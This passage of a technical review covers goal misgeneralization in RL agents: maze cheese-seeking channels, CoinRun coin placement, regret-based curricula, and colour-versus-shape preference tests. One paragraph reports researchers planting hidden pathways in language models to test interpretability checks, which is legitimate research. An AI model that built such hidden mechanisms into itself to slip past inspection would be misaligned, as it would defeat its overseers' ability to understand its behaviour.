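Mini and colleagues were also surprised that subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector work together without interfering. Both edits favour the corner, so this is weaker evidence for separate pulls than it may seem. A harder test would be to weaken the pull towards the corner while leaving the pull towards the cheese intact, which none of the vector experiments managed. A single conditional rule, "go to cheese if it registers strongly enough, otherwise go to the top right", would therefore explain these results too.

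### Direction channels in the last layer

The course project on the same network examined the last convolutional layer. Its author took two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other, and looked for the channels whose activations differed most between the two mazes.

Several channels correspond to directions. The sum of channel 121's activations is high when the mouse should go up, and the sum of channel 73's is high when it should go right. A high sum almost always points along the path to the cheese when the cheese is in the top-right 5×5 block, as in training, but often points to the corner when the cheese is outside that block.

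For channel 73, the author selected 25×25 mazes in which the cheese was outside the block, the mouse was on the decision square, and the total was above 30. Going right led to the cheese in only 33 percent of these mazes and to the corner in the rest, but right was still the most probable move in 98 percent. The later layers thus acted on the signal in the same way as in training, but the signal no longer pointed to the cheese. Part of the contrast may come from distance, which the author did not control for. The decision square is usually closer to the cheese when the cheese is in the block.

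The author also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of size 15×15 with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The share of runs that reached the cheese rose from 40 to 52 percent. This shows that the channel affects where runs end, but not that it contains a goal. Reaching the bottom-right corner rarely requires going up, so anything that makes the mouse go up less should help. Repeating the test with cheese in the top left, where the mouse often needs to go up, would show whether the channel makes the mouse less likely to reach the cheese in general or only when the cheese is near the bottom.

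The two sets of experiments suggest that the network computes whether to head for the cheese or the corner somewhere between its middle and its last convolutional layer. Halfway through the network, some channels track the cheese's location. By the last convolutional layer, the network has channels for directions, which can point to either destination.

### A uniform shift in Heist

A 2026 master's project at the University of Cape Town extended this work to Heist, another Procgen game. The player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks in front of a gem. The student trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers and tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in 93 percent of runs.

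The student then added the same number to every activation in one layer. With 4.8 added in the last convolutional layer, the agent went to the green key first in 94 percent of runs, and with 5.8 subtracted, it went to the red key first in 52 percent. The agent could still find its way around the maze, though it more often collected nothing when the shift was extreme.

In ordinary runs, many activations are strongly negative at the start of a level in regions the agent has yet to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. A positive shift may work by making the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This doesn't explain why a negative shift leads to the red key. In an earlier layer, a small positive shift of 0.3 led to the red key in 75 percent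 of runs, so the effect of a shift is hard to predict.

The Heist network seems to represent its targets differently from the maze network. In the layers where the shifts worked best, few of its channels track a single object. Most respond to all four objects, at different strengths. Vectors like the cheese vector worked much less well in the Heist network. Networks trained on such games therefore may not all contain a channel like channel 55.

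### Does channel 55 encode a belief or a motivation?

Mini and colleagues originally described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected that it might only encode where the cheese is, much as a person's belief about where their keys are affects which room they search but not how much they want the keys.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for a part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. On this view, a motivation has to be made of parts that aren't themselves motivations, and a signal for the cheese's location can be one of those parts. Grietzer added that editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The channels may therefore feed separate computations that each favour the cheese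 under different conditions.

The experiments support the reader's description of what the channel contains. An edit to channel 55 changes which place attracts the mouse, and the mouse ignores the new place under much the same conditions as it ignores real cheese. If the edit made the cheese matter more, we would expect those conditions to change too. The distinction matters little for predicting where runs end, since both kinds of edit change the action probabilities, but it matters more for control. Someone who can only move the apparent location of the cheese can't make the mouse pursue cheese in places where it would normally ignore it.

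### Edits outside the network's normal range

The network would not by itself produce a value of +5.5 at one point in a channel without matching activity in the other channels. The mouse's response could therefore come from a mechanism that the network never uses in ordinary play.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The network has three hidden units and chooses A if their outputs add up to more than zero. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit and never the third. They calculate the average difference between the classes and add it to an input from class B. The network now chooses A, as intended, but only because the third unit has become active. Someone who looked only at the answer would wrongly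 conclude that the edit had revealed how the network recognizes class A.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that checking how far edited activations are from normal ones doesn't work well as a safeguard against misleading results. They planted hidden pathways in language models so they would know which edits relied on them. On one task, edits that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than edits that succeeded through the ordinary mechanism. The size of the +5.5 edit is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the result is misleading.

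The resampling test is less vulnerable to this problem because the network itself produced the values in each replaced channel. But the test still combines channels from different mazes, and Grant and colleagues prove that mixing parts of natural activations can produce unnatural ones. One of the Heist experiments also stayed within the normal range. It set activations in three arms of the cross to zero, a value they often take in ordinary play, and the agent went into the fourth arm every time.

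Liu and Chen propose a better check that limits units in later layers to the values they take in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect survives. It worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. In the maze, one could record the later layers' activations in runs with real cheese at the target, then keep them within the recorded ranges while editing channel 55. If the mouse still went to the target, it would be more likely that the edit works through the same mechanism as real cheese.

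## Retraining on levels where object and place come apart

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a policy that would keep the mouse in an empty corner loses no reward, so training doesn't correct it. If the cheese is elsewhere in some levels, a mouse that stays in the corner gets no reward in them, and training can begin to weaken the policy's tendency to end up there. Researchers have varied how many such levels training includes and how far the object is from its usual place. Brown and Young pose the wider problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training, including training on several objects in sequence.

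### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. When the share was 2 percent, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often. Larger shares reduced these misses further.

The researchers also counted how often each agent died or got stuck in levels like the ones it trained on, where the coin is usually at the end. This checks that the agents could still play. These counts can't be combined with the misses to work out how many test runs ended at the coin, because the misses were counted on a different kind of level.

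DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. It trained agents on levels with the coin placed at random between a chosen point and the end, and repeated this for different choices of that point. Agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. In most of their training levels, the coin was somewhat short of the end, so the share of informative levels was far above 2 percent.

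CoinRun's moving view may explain why such a narrow range was enough. A coin on a platform looks much the same in the middle of a level as near the end, unless the end wall is in sight, so what the network learned to do near a coin could carry over to other positions. In the maze, by contrast, the image shows the whole grid, so the network can distinguish cheese near the corner from cheese elsewhere.

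### Widening the cheese region

The maze networks needed a wider range of cheese locations. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear from 1×1 to 16×16 squares. The policies got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze as this region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues found that the *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

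*n* = 2 probably resembles *n* = 1 because of how the mazes are generated. In the top-right 2×2 block, the corner is always open, the square diagonal to it is always wall, and at least one of the other two is open. If only one is open, the mouse has to cross it to reach the corner, so it finds the cheese anywhere in the block. If both are open, the mouse enters through one of them, and the cheese is at most one step beyond the corner. A policy that goes to the corner is therefore nearly perfect in these levels.

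At *n* = 3, the block contains four cells joined by up to three openings, so it has at most seven open squares. The route to the corner may cover only three of them. This is the smallest size at which the cheese can be on a side branch that a mouse heading for the corner would pass, and also the smallest at which Mini and colleagues report pursuit of cheese further away. There is only one network per size, so the match could be a coincidence.

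It also shows that the share of informative levels isn't the only thing that matters. At *n* = 3, a policy that went straight to the corner and stayed there would fail in many training levels, but the cheese is always within a few squares of the corner. A policy can therefore succeed by searching that small area, without learning to follow cheese across the maze.

### Further training with an inferred reward

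Armstrong and colleagues tried to redirect a trained CoinRun agent without any new reward from the game. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly right, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

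A person can choose between the two candidate rewards by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each and picking the coin. The agent then trained on levels with randomly placed coins, using ACE's estimate of the coin reward, for another 100,000 steps, or 0.05% of the original 200 million. A "prudent" version skipped the person's choice and maximized the average of the two candidate rewards.

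| Agent | Coin taken in 50,000 new levels |
|---|---|
| Rightward script | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, coin reward picked by a person | 71.70% |

The last agent beats the script by 16.20 percentage points, more than four times the standard agent's margin. Unlike the standard agent, it turns back for a coin it has passed, so the coin's basin includes states to the coin's right. It also jumps straight to a coin beside the monsters that stop the standard agent.

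The agent still fails to get the coin in 28 percent of levels. A comparison with an agent trained from the start on randomly placed coins with the true reward would have shown how many of these levels a well-trained agent can complete. Because ACE is proprietary, readers can't check how it arrived at these two candidates.

The prudent agent may have scored lower partly because of the order in which it had to collect the rewards. If touching the coin also ended episodes in the further training, an agent could get both rewards only by running to the end of the level first and then coming back for the coin, which gives it more chances to die or get stuck.

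### Distinguishing levels and regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide a theory of how many such levels are enough, which requires defining which levels count. *V*(π; θ) denotes the average discounted reward that policy π earns in level θ. The true reward here is for reaching the cheese, and the proxy reward is for reaching the corner.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true reward. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training in such a level never discourages going to the corner. A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the highest possible true reward by more than *C*.

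The phrase "at least one" makes the second definition broader than it looks. If walls cut off the corner but not the cheese, every policy does equally badly on the proxy, so all of them count as best for it, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a policy that tries to reach the corner might happen to run into the cheese.

The regret of a policy in a level is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy there:

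*G*(π; θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ).

A low reward doesn't always mean high regret. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns zero reward and so has zero regret. But regret is nearly as high as it can be when the mouse could reach the cheese and sits in the corner instead.

### Why ordinary training can leave the corner habit in place

Ordinary training is meant to maximize average reward over a fixed mix of levels. No real training run reaches the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training ends with a policy within ε of the best average. They scale rewards so that each episode earns between 0 and 1 in total. The share of *C*-distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

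Their first theorem is that if α is at most ε, some policy passes in training but follows the proxy perfectly in deployment, where its average reward is more than β*C* below the best possible.

The proof constructs a policy that does something that is best for the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, chooses one of the options that lose more than *C*. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than *C* in a fraction β of the levels.

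For example, suppose the cheese is away from its usual corner in 2 percent of training levels, ignoring it lowers the reward by 0.9 in each of those levels, and training stops once the average reward is within 0.05 of the best possible. A policy that ignores the cheese loses 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 on average, which is within that limit. If the cheese is away from the corner in every deployment level, the same policy loses 0.9 on average and fails almost completely.

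The condition in the theorem is sufficient but not necessary. With a loss of 0.9 per level, the policy in the example would stay within the tolerance until distinguishing levels made up more than 5.6 percent of training. Even at 10 percent, a policy could ignore the cheese in just over half of the distinguishing levels and still be within the tolerance.

The theorem shows that such policies pass, but not that training will find one. Policies that go to the cheese also pass, and which kind emerges depends on what the network learns most easily. The theorem implies that more training should help, because it reduces ε by bringing the policy closer to the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in a game where the proxy is a dish instead of the corner. When 0.1 percent of the levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually overcame the habit of going to the dish after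 200 million steps. With smaller shares, ordinary training still performed worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

### Why worst-case regret removes it

Under an objective called minimax expected regret, an adversary (a program with access to the policy) picks the levels where the policy's average regret is highest, and training tries to make that worst-case regret as small as possible. The second theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible has an average return within ε of the best possible in every mix of levels.

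The policy sees the whole level, so a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly, with zero regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary might choose, including the mix found in deployment.

In the example, the adversary would pick only distinguishing levels. A policy that ignores the cheese has a regret of 0.9 on those levels, far above the tolerance of 0.05. Their rarity in the original mix doesn't matter as long as the adversary can find them.

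Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that stays within ε of the best in every possible mix must satisfy this objective. Both results follow almost directly from the definition of the objective, which already covers every level. The remaining difficulty is finding the worst levels. If the adversary's choice falls short of the true worst case by η, the guarantee loosens from ε to ε + η. The theory also assumes that the game gives the correct reward in distinguishing levels, which is easy to arrange when the goal is cheese but may not be for more complicated goals.

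The guarantee is weaker for CoinRun because the player sees only part of the level. Two levels could look identical at a fork, with the coin out of sight along the upper path in one and the lower path in the other. No single policy can play both perfectly, so some regret is unavoidable. If the adversary can find levels with a lot of unavoidable regret, training may not push the policy to improve on easier ones.

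Even in a fully visible maze, a small regret doesn't guarantee that the mouse goes straight to the cheese. These experiments discounted reward by 0.1 percent per step, so a detour of 51 steps reduces the return by less than 0.05. A mouse could visit the corner first, find it empty, then go to the cheese and still satisfy the theorem at that tolerance, but it could not stay in the corner.

An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret would be useless, because it could pick levels where the cheese is walled off and no policy can improve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most settings about 80 percent of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, and the resulting policies performed badly even with the cheese in the corner.

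### Corner habits in newly written grid mazes

For their main experiments, the team wrote three games on a 13×13 grid. In their version of the cheese game, each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall, so the mazes can contain loops and open areas. Instead of a colour image, the network receives grids of yes-or-no values that mark where the walls, mouse and cheese are. An episode lasts at most 128 steps.

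The mouse starts on a random open square, whereas in Procgen it always starts at the bottom left. Ordinary training therefore gives the policy practice at reaching the corner from all over the maze. If the policy learns to head for the corner, the mouse will probably end up there in a test level from most of the starting squares that have a path to it.

The team mixed levels that had the cheese in the corner with levels that had it on a random square. The random-square levels made up 0.001 to 10 percent of the mix, and the team also trained policies at 0 and 100 percent for comparison. Each policy trained for 200 million steps.

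With ordinary training, policies kept heading for the corner until about 10 percent of the training levels placed the goal object elsewhere. Every regret-based method prevented this at 1 percent, and some did so at much lower shares. The strongest method, which could calculate regret exactly, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The policies that were better at reaching the cheese seem mostly to have gone to it directly, without checking the corner first. As policies improved at reaching the cheese, they scored lower on reaching the corner, and a mouse that always checked the corner first would have scored well on both.

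### How the adversary finds the rare levels

The adversary in these experiments is a sorting procedure, with no neural network of its own. It keeps a store of 4,096 levels and repeats two kinds of round:

1. It generates new levels from the original mix, runs the current policy in them, estimates its regret, and keeps those with the highest estimates. The policy does not train on these runs.
2. It draws levels from the store, favouring high regret, trains the policy on them, and updates their estimates.

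A policy that heads for the corner soon masters the levels with the cheese in the corner, so the regret on those levels falls and they drop out of the store. Levels with the cheese elsewhere remain and take up a growing share of training until the policy learns to go to the cheese and the regret on them falls too.

This procedure, called robust prioritized level replay, can use only the levels it happens to generate. If each of the 256 parallel games receives a new level in every generating round, the procedure generates about three million levels during training. If 1 percent of them were distinguishing, there would be about 31,000, enough to fill the store several times over, but if only 0.001 percent were, there would be about 31.

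A second method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of levels it has just used for training. It makes twelve random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, no change moved the cheese, so ACCEL couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but it could make more from the few it found. When the team let the edits place the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the habit even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix, because the edits created them.

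To select levels this way, both methods play about two extra rounds to measure regret for each round of training, which lengthened a run from about 40 minutes to about 80. The extra play alone doesn't seem to explain their advantage. In the dish game, ordinary training still did worse than most of these methods at the lowest shares, even after seven times as many steps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also restricted the cheese in distinguishing levels to a block around the corner and varied the block's size. Ordinary training performed badly at every size, even when the block covered the whole maze, so the experiment doesn't show how much block size matters to ordinary training when distinguishing levels are common. The regret-based methods increased the share of these levels and in some cases produced policies that found cheese anywhere in the maze. So a policy that sees the cheese only near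 the corner during training can still learn to find it elsewhere, at least in this game.

### When the estimates of regret are wrong

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible reward in a level. In the cheese game, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds it. More complicated games usually have no such algorithm, so the team also tested a way to estimate regret in any game, by subtracting the mouse's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there.

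The regret estimate depends on the mouse sometimes reaching the cheese by chance. If it has never done so in a level, its highest reward there is zero, so the estimated regret is also zero, although the true regret may be close to 1. This error becomes more likely the more reliably the mouse heads for the corner. In the cheese game, the mouse must have reached the cheese by chance often enough, since even the methods that used this estimate avoided the corner habit at 1 percent.

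Distinguishing levels weren't common enough in the third game, Keys and Chests, where the mouse collects keys and uses one to open each chest. Only chests give reward. Ordinary training levels have three keys and ten chests, so a policy that collects every key it can find does well. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a policy that keeps collecting keys wastes time. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level.

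Suppose the mouse has opened one of the three chests in every run so far of a distinguishing level. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, while the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. In an ordinary level, it opens 2.5 chests on average and has once opened all three, so the estimated and true regret are both 0.5. An adversary using the estimate keeps the ordinary level and drops the distinguishing level, where the policy most needs training.

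The results fit this explanation. With only three chests in the maze, the mouse rarely earned a high reward by chance, and the adversary didn't raise the share of distinguishing levels as it did in the other games. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. It also did worse than the simpler replay method, probably because making copies multiplies the effect of a wrong choice. When the team checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests and gave ACCEL the exact maximum reward, it succeeded at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels.

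Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims to estimate regret more accurately. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites evidence that two common estimates correlate poorly with how much a policy can learn from a level. Its method instead selects levels by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the policy's success rate.

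That score may suit general training better than this problem. It is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails. A level in which the mouse always ends up in the empty corner would therefore score no higher than one it has mastered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this kind of selection as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

### Which cheese positions lead to the cheese

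An average over test levels doesn't show which levels the policy fails. The team's map of 122 cheese positions in one maze does show where it fails. The maze is a 13×13 grid, so 122 positions and the start leave 46 squares for walls, close to the expected quarter.

The "blind spots" that remain in some maps show the difference between the two objectives. Suppose 10 percent of training levels have this layout, with the cheese equally often in each of the 122 positions. Each position then makes up less than a thousandth of training, so a policy that always fails there loses less than 0.001 of its average reward. Even if all the training levels had this layout, a policy could always fail at six positions and still be within 0.05 of the best average reward. A policy within 0.05 of the best worst-case regret could have no complete blind spots, except at positions that walls cut off.

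A blind spot in a policy from a regret-based method is therefore evidence that training fell short of its objective. However, the maps are a small sample, since each shows only the first of eight training runs in a single layout. They also show only reward, so a blind spot could mean that the mouse stayed in the corner, settled elsewhere or was still wandering.

### Why 2 percent and 10 percent need not agree

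Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels greatly improved CoinRun agents, while the grid mazes needed about 10 percent. Part of the difference comes from how the two figures were measured. For CoinRun, 2 percent is the smallest nonzero share anyone tried, so the true threshold could be lower. It could also be above 2 percent under a stricter standard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2 percent result as preventing goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues originally reported only a large improvement, with further gains from more randomization, and they counted missed coins instead of average reward.

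The CoinRun agents improved greatly and the maze policies did not, but lost reward doesn't explain the difference, because ignoring the object lowers average reward by about the same amount in both. A standard CoinRun agent takes a randomly placed coin in about 59 percent of levels anyway, so ignoring the coin reduces its reward by about 0.4 per level on a scale from 0 to 1. If 2 percent of levels have a randomly placed coin, this lowers the average reward by 0.008. In the grid maze, ignoring the cheese in 1 percent of levels lowers the average by at most 0.01.

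Learning to go to the object instead of the usual place may be harder in the maze than in CoinRun. A CoinRun player only needs to adjust slightly when a coin comes into view, such as by jumping a little earlier, and it often reaches the coin by accident, which gives PPO rewarded examples to reinforce. The mouse has to find a route to any square in the maze, often away from the corner, and it reaches the cheese by accident less often.

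The training settings also differed. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, was ten times lower in the grid experiments than in Langosco's. In the cheese game, the bonus for unpredictable actions was also ten times smaller. Both differences could make an established habit slower to change, and a smaller bonus leaves fewer accidental successes to learn from. Nobody has run the two games with matching settings, which would be the simplest way to measure their effect.

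The threshold varies between games in the same set of experiments. In the dish game, ordinary training succeeded with only 1 percent distinguishing levels. The network in that game receives the dish's position in several identical channels, and the team varied the number of channels. With one channel, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares of distinguishing levels, but with more channels it was much more likely to produce policies that went to the dish. The levels and rewards were the same throughout, so the share of distinguishing levels needed depends on how easily the network can pick up the proxy.

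## Mazes with two or more kinds of object

If the reward object can be anywhere in a maze, its position is no longer a proxy for it, but its colour or shape may be. A network trained to reach a yellow line could be heading for yellow objects or for lines, and either would earn full reward in training. To tell which, researchers put two objects in a test maze, each sharing one feature with the trained object. Both possible goals in this test are visible objects, whereas in the test with the corner and the cheese, one was a location.

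### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen mazes with the cheese replaced by a yellow line on a random square, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, excluding runs in which it had to pass through the red line. In the 2021 version of the paper, Koch and colleagues report that an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

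In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the test was uneven because the gem was visible to the network more often than the line. The game draws a 512×512 picture and shrinks it to 64×64 for the network, which can make small objects vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

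If these disappearances are independent, an agent with no preference would reach the gem first in 65 percent of levels by going to whichever object it can see and picking at random when it sees both or neither. This would rise to 85 percent if it always picked the gem when it saw both. The measured 89 percent is therefore still good evidence of a preference for the gem, but it should be compared with a baseline nearer to 65 percent than to 50.

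### A thousand agents and three colour grids

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the test. They redrew the objects in pure colours, fixed the maze size at 5×5, and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained five groups of 100 agents and one of 512. Agents in the same group differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Every agent played the same 1,000 levels in each test.

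They also measured how often an agent touched an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object first in about 20 percent of runs, so they treated reaching one object first in 80 percent of runs as a full preference for it.

In a repeat of the original test, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. This difference is odd if the agents simply follow yellow, since neither line is yellow.

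The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is red and green together. Against a black background, the objects appear in the grids like this:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

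An agent may learn to find the yellow line using only the green grid. It can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to follow colour. A green line looks identical to the training line, so the agent goes to it and appears to follow shape. An agent that uses the red grid does the reverse. Both grids work equally well in training, so which one an agent uses can depend on the seed.

The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. The original game has textured backgrounds with an uneven mix of colours, which could make one grid more useful. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Across agents, the choice between those two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation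 in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears in only one grid, where a yellow line looks the same, so all of these agents should have chosen a yellow line over a red gem. But about half pursued the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. The green part of the yellow line may have deterred those that chose the gem. In other tests, agents trained on the red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps treating them as walls.

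### What the random seed can change

With 1,000 levels per test, sampling error in an agent's preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points, too small to explain the large differences between agents. Some agents were outliers. Of 512 trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in only one grid.

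The 89 percent in the original test therefore applies to particular trained networks, and another seed could give a different figure. The maps and activation results from the *n* = 5 cheese network could also differ with another seed. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a 2026 release of 140 fine-tuned versions of a Minecraft agent, lets researchers study the effect of training randomness in a much richer game. The original agent had once killed villagers standing under leaves, apparently mistaking them for tree trunks.

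Even a single agent may not consistently prefer one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between them was often "inexplicable". They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the choice.

### Surplus keys and the inventory display

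Langosco's team tested an agent in an earlier version of Keys and Chests, which they adapted from Heist. Here too, only opening chests earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Similarly, the Heist agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* usually fetched the blue key first even when there were no locks to open.

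Keys and Chests displays collected keys as icons in the top-right corner of the image. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these icons, leaving chests unopened. Koch and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

No designer put this end state in the game. A real key disappears when the player touches it, which removes whatever attracted the player there. The icons remain because walking towards them doesn't collect them. Once the player is as close as it can get, it stays there because the image hardly changes from step to step, which is also why the CoinRun player keeps jumping against the end wall.

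The end state also depends on the player's earlier actions, because the icons appear only while it holds keys. An agent that opened a chest after each key would seldom see many of them. The training levels had plenty of chests to use keys on, but in the test levels keys pile up in the inventory. Once the player has collected every key in the maze, the icons are the only keys left in the image. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who rebuilt the game for regret-based training, put the inventory in a separate input channel, which should make an agent less likely to confuse the icons with keys in the maze.

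### Brown and Young's 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young tested such choices more systematically. Their training objects were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, 108 in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

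In the 8×8 mazes, the agent and the objects were placed on random squares, and every open square was reachable. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, for a total of about 3 million runs across all agents.

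They summarized each agent's choices by giving every object a score:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A in 73 percent of the runs that reach either object. If B also scores 1 more than C, then A scores 2 more than C, and the agent should choose A over C in 88 percent. We can therefore use the model to predict choices between pairs that weren't in its data. The model would be wrong for an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

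Reaching neither object within the 200-step limit has a fixed score of zero. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the model predicts that the agent reaches A in 58 percent of runs, B in 21 percent and neither in 21 percent. Objects scored below zero on average, so an agent usually had little tendency to go to an object just because it was there.

Brown and Young tested the scores by fitting them on three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicting the rest. The predictions were 89.73 percent accurate on average across 298 agents, including 190 more that had trained in other ways, mostly with a second, worthless object in the maze. This average excludes near-ties, in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

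The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. Some of that error is noise, since even a perfect model would be off by about 4 points on average when each even choice is run 100 times. The scores summarize the agents' behavior well, but they don't show that an agent compares the objects' worth. They could also reflect how closely each object resembles the training object in the network's early layers.

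### Earlier goals persist and hinder later ones

An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds, alongside its new preference for crosses. The other two-stage agents showed the same pattern. The second stage did not discourage the old preferences, because the mazes no longer contained the blue diamond and a tendency to approach it did not reduce the agent's reward.

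If the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also hindered learning about the second. An agent trained on a red object and then a red cross preferred red more strongly, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because going to red things already earned reward in the second stage, so training had little left to correct. In some of these cases, performance didn't drop when the goal changed.

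Swapping the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's latent policy gradients method predicts an agent's preferences without using its test runs. It simulates training with ten adjustable numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. In the simplest version, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's score is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Each stage of simulated training raises the goal's score towards a fixed target, and features that networks learn easily receive a larger share of the increase.

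For example, suppose the target is 3, every value starts at 0, and shapes gain twice as much as colours. Training on a red diamond gives red a value of 1 and diamond a value of 2. A red cross now scores 1, so the next stage has to add only 2 points, 0.67 to red and 1.33 to cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.67 | 2 | 1.33 |
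| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

This small model reproduces the main findings. The diamond keeps its value, red gets stronger, and cross gains less than it would alone. After the second row's training, the model predicts that the agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross 66 percent of the time, although the agent trained on a cross more recently. If the first goal were a blue diamond, the goals would share no feature, and the order of training would make no difference.

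The full method also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 settings, which Brown and Young fitted once for all 298 agents. They compared it with a version that ignores the order of the stages and one that uses only the last stage:

| Method | Correct, using raw rates | Correct, after removing runs that reached neither |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.71% | 79.03% |
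| Order ignored | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 71.69% |

Removing the runs that reached neither object can't change which object the agent reached more often, so the two columns must differ because they exclude different pairs as near-ties. Rates of 3 and 1 percent are only 2 points apart, but they become 75 and 25 percent after rescaling, so the second column includes pairs where only a handful of runs reached either object. The second column is probably more comparable to the 89.73 percent from the fitted scores.

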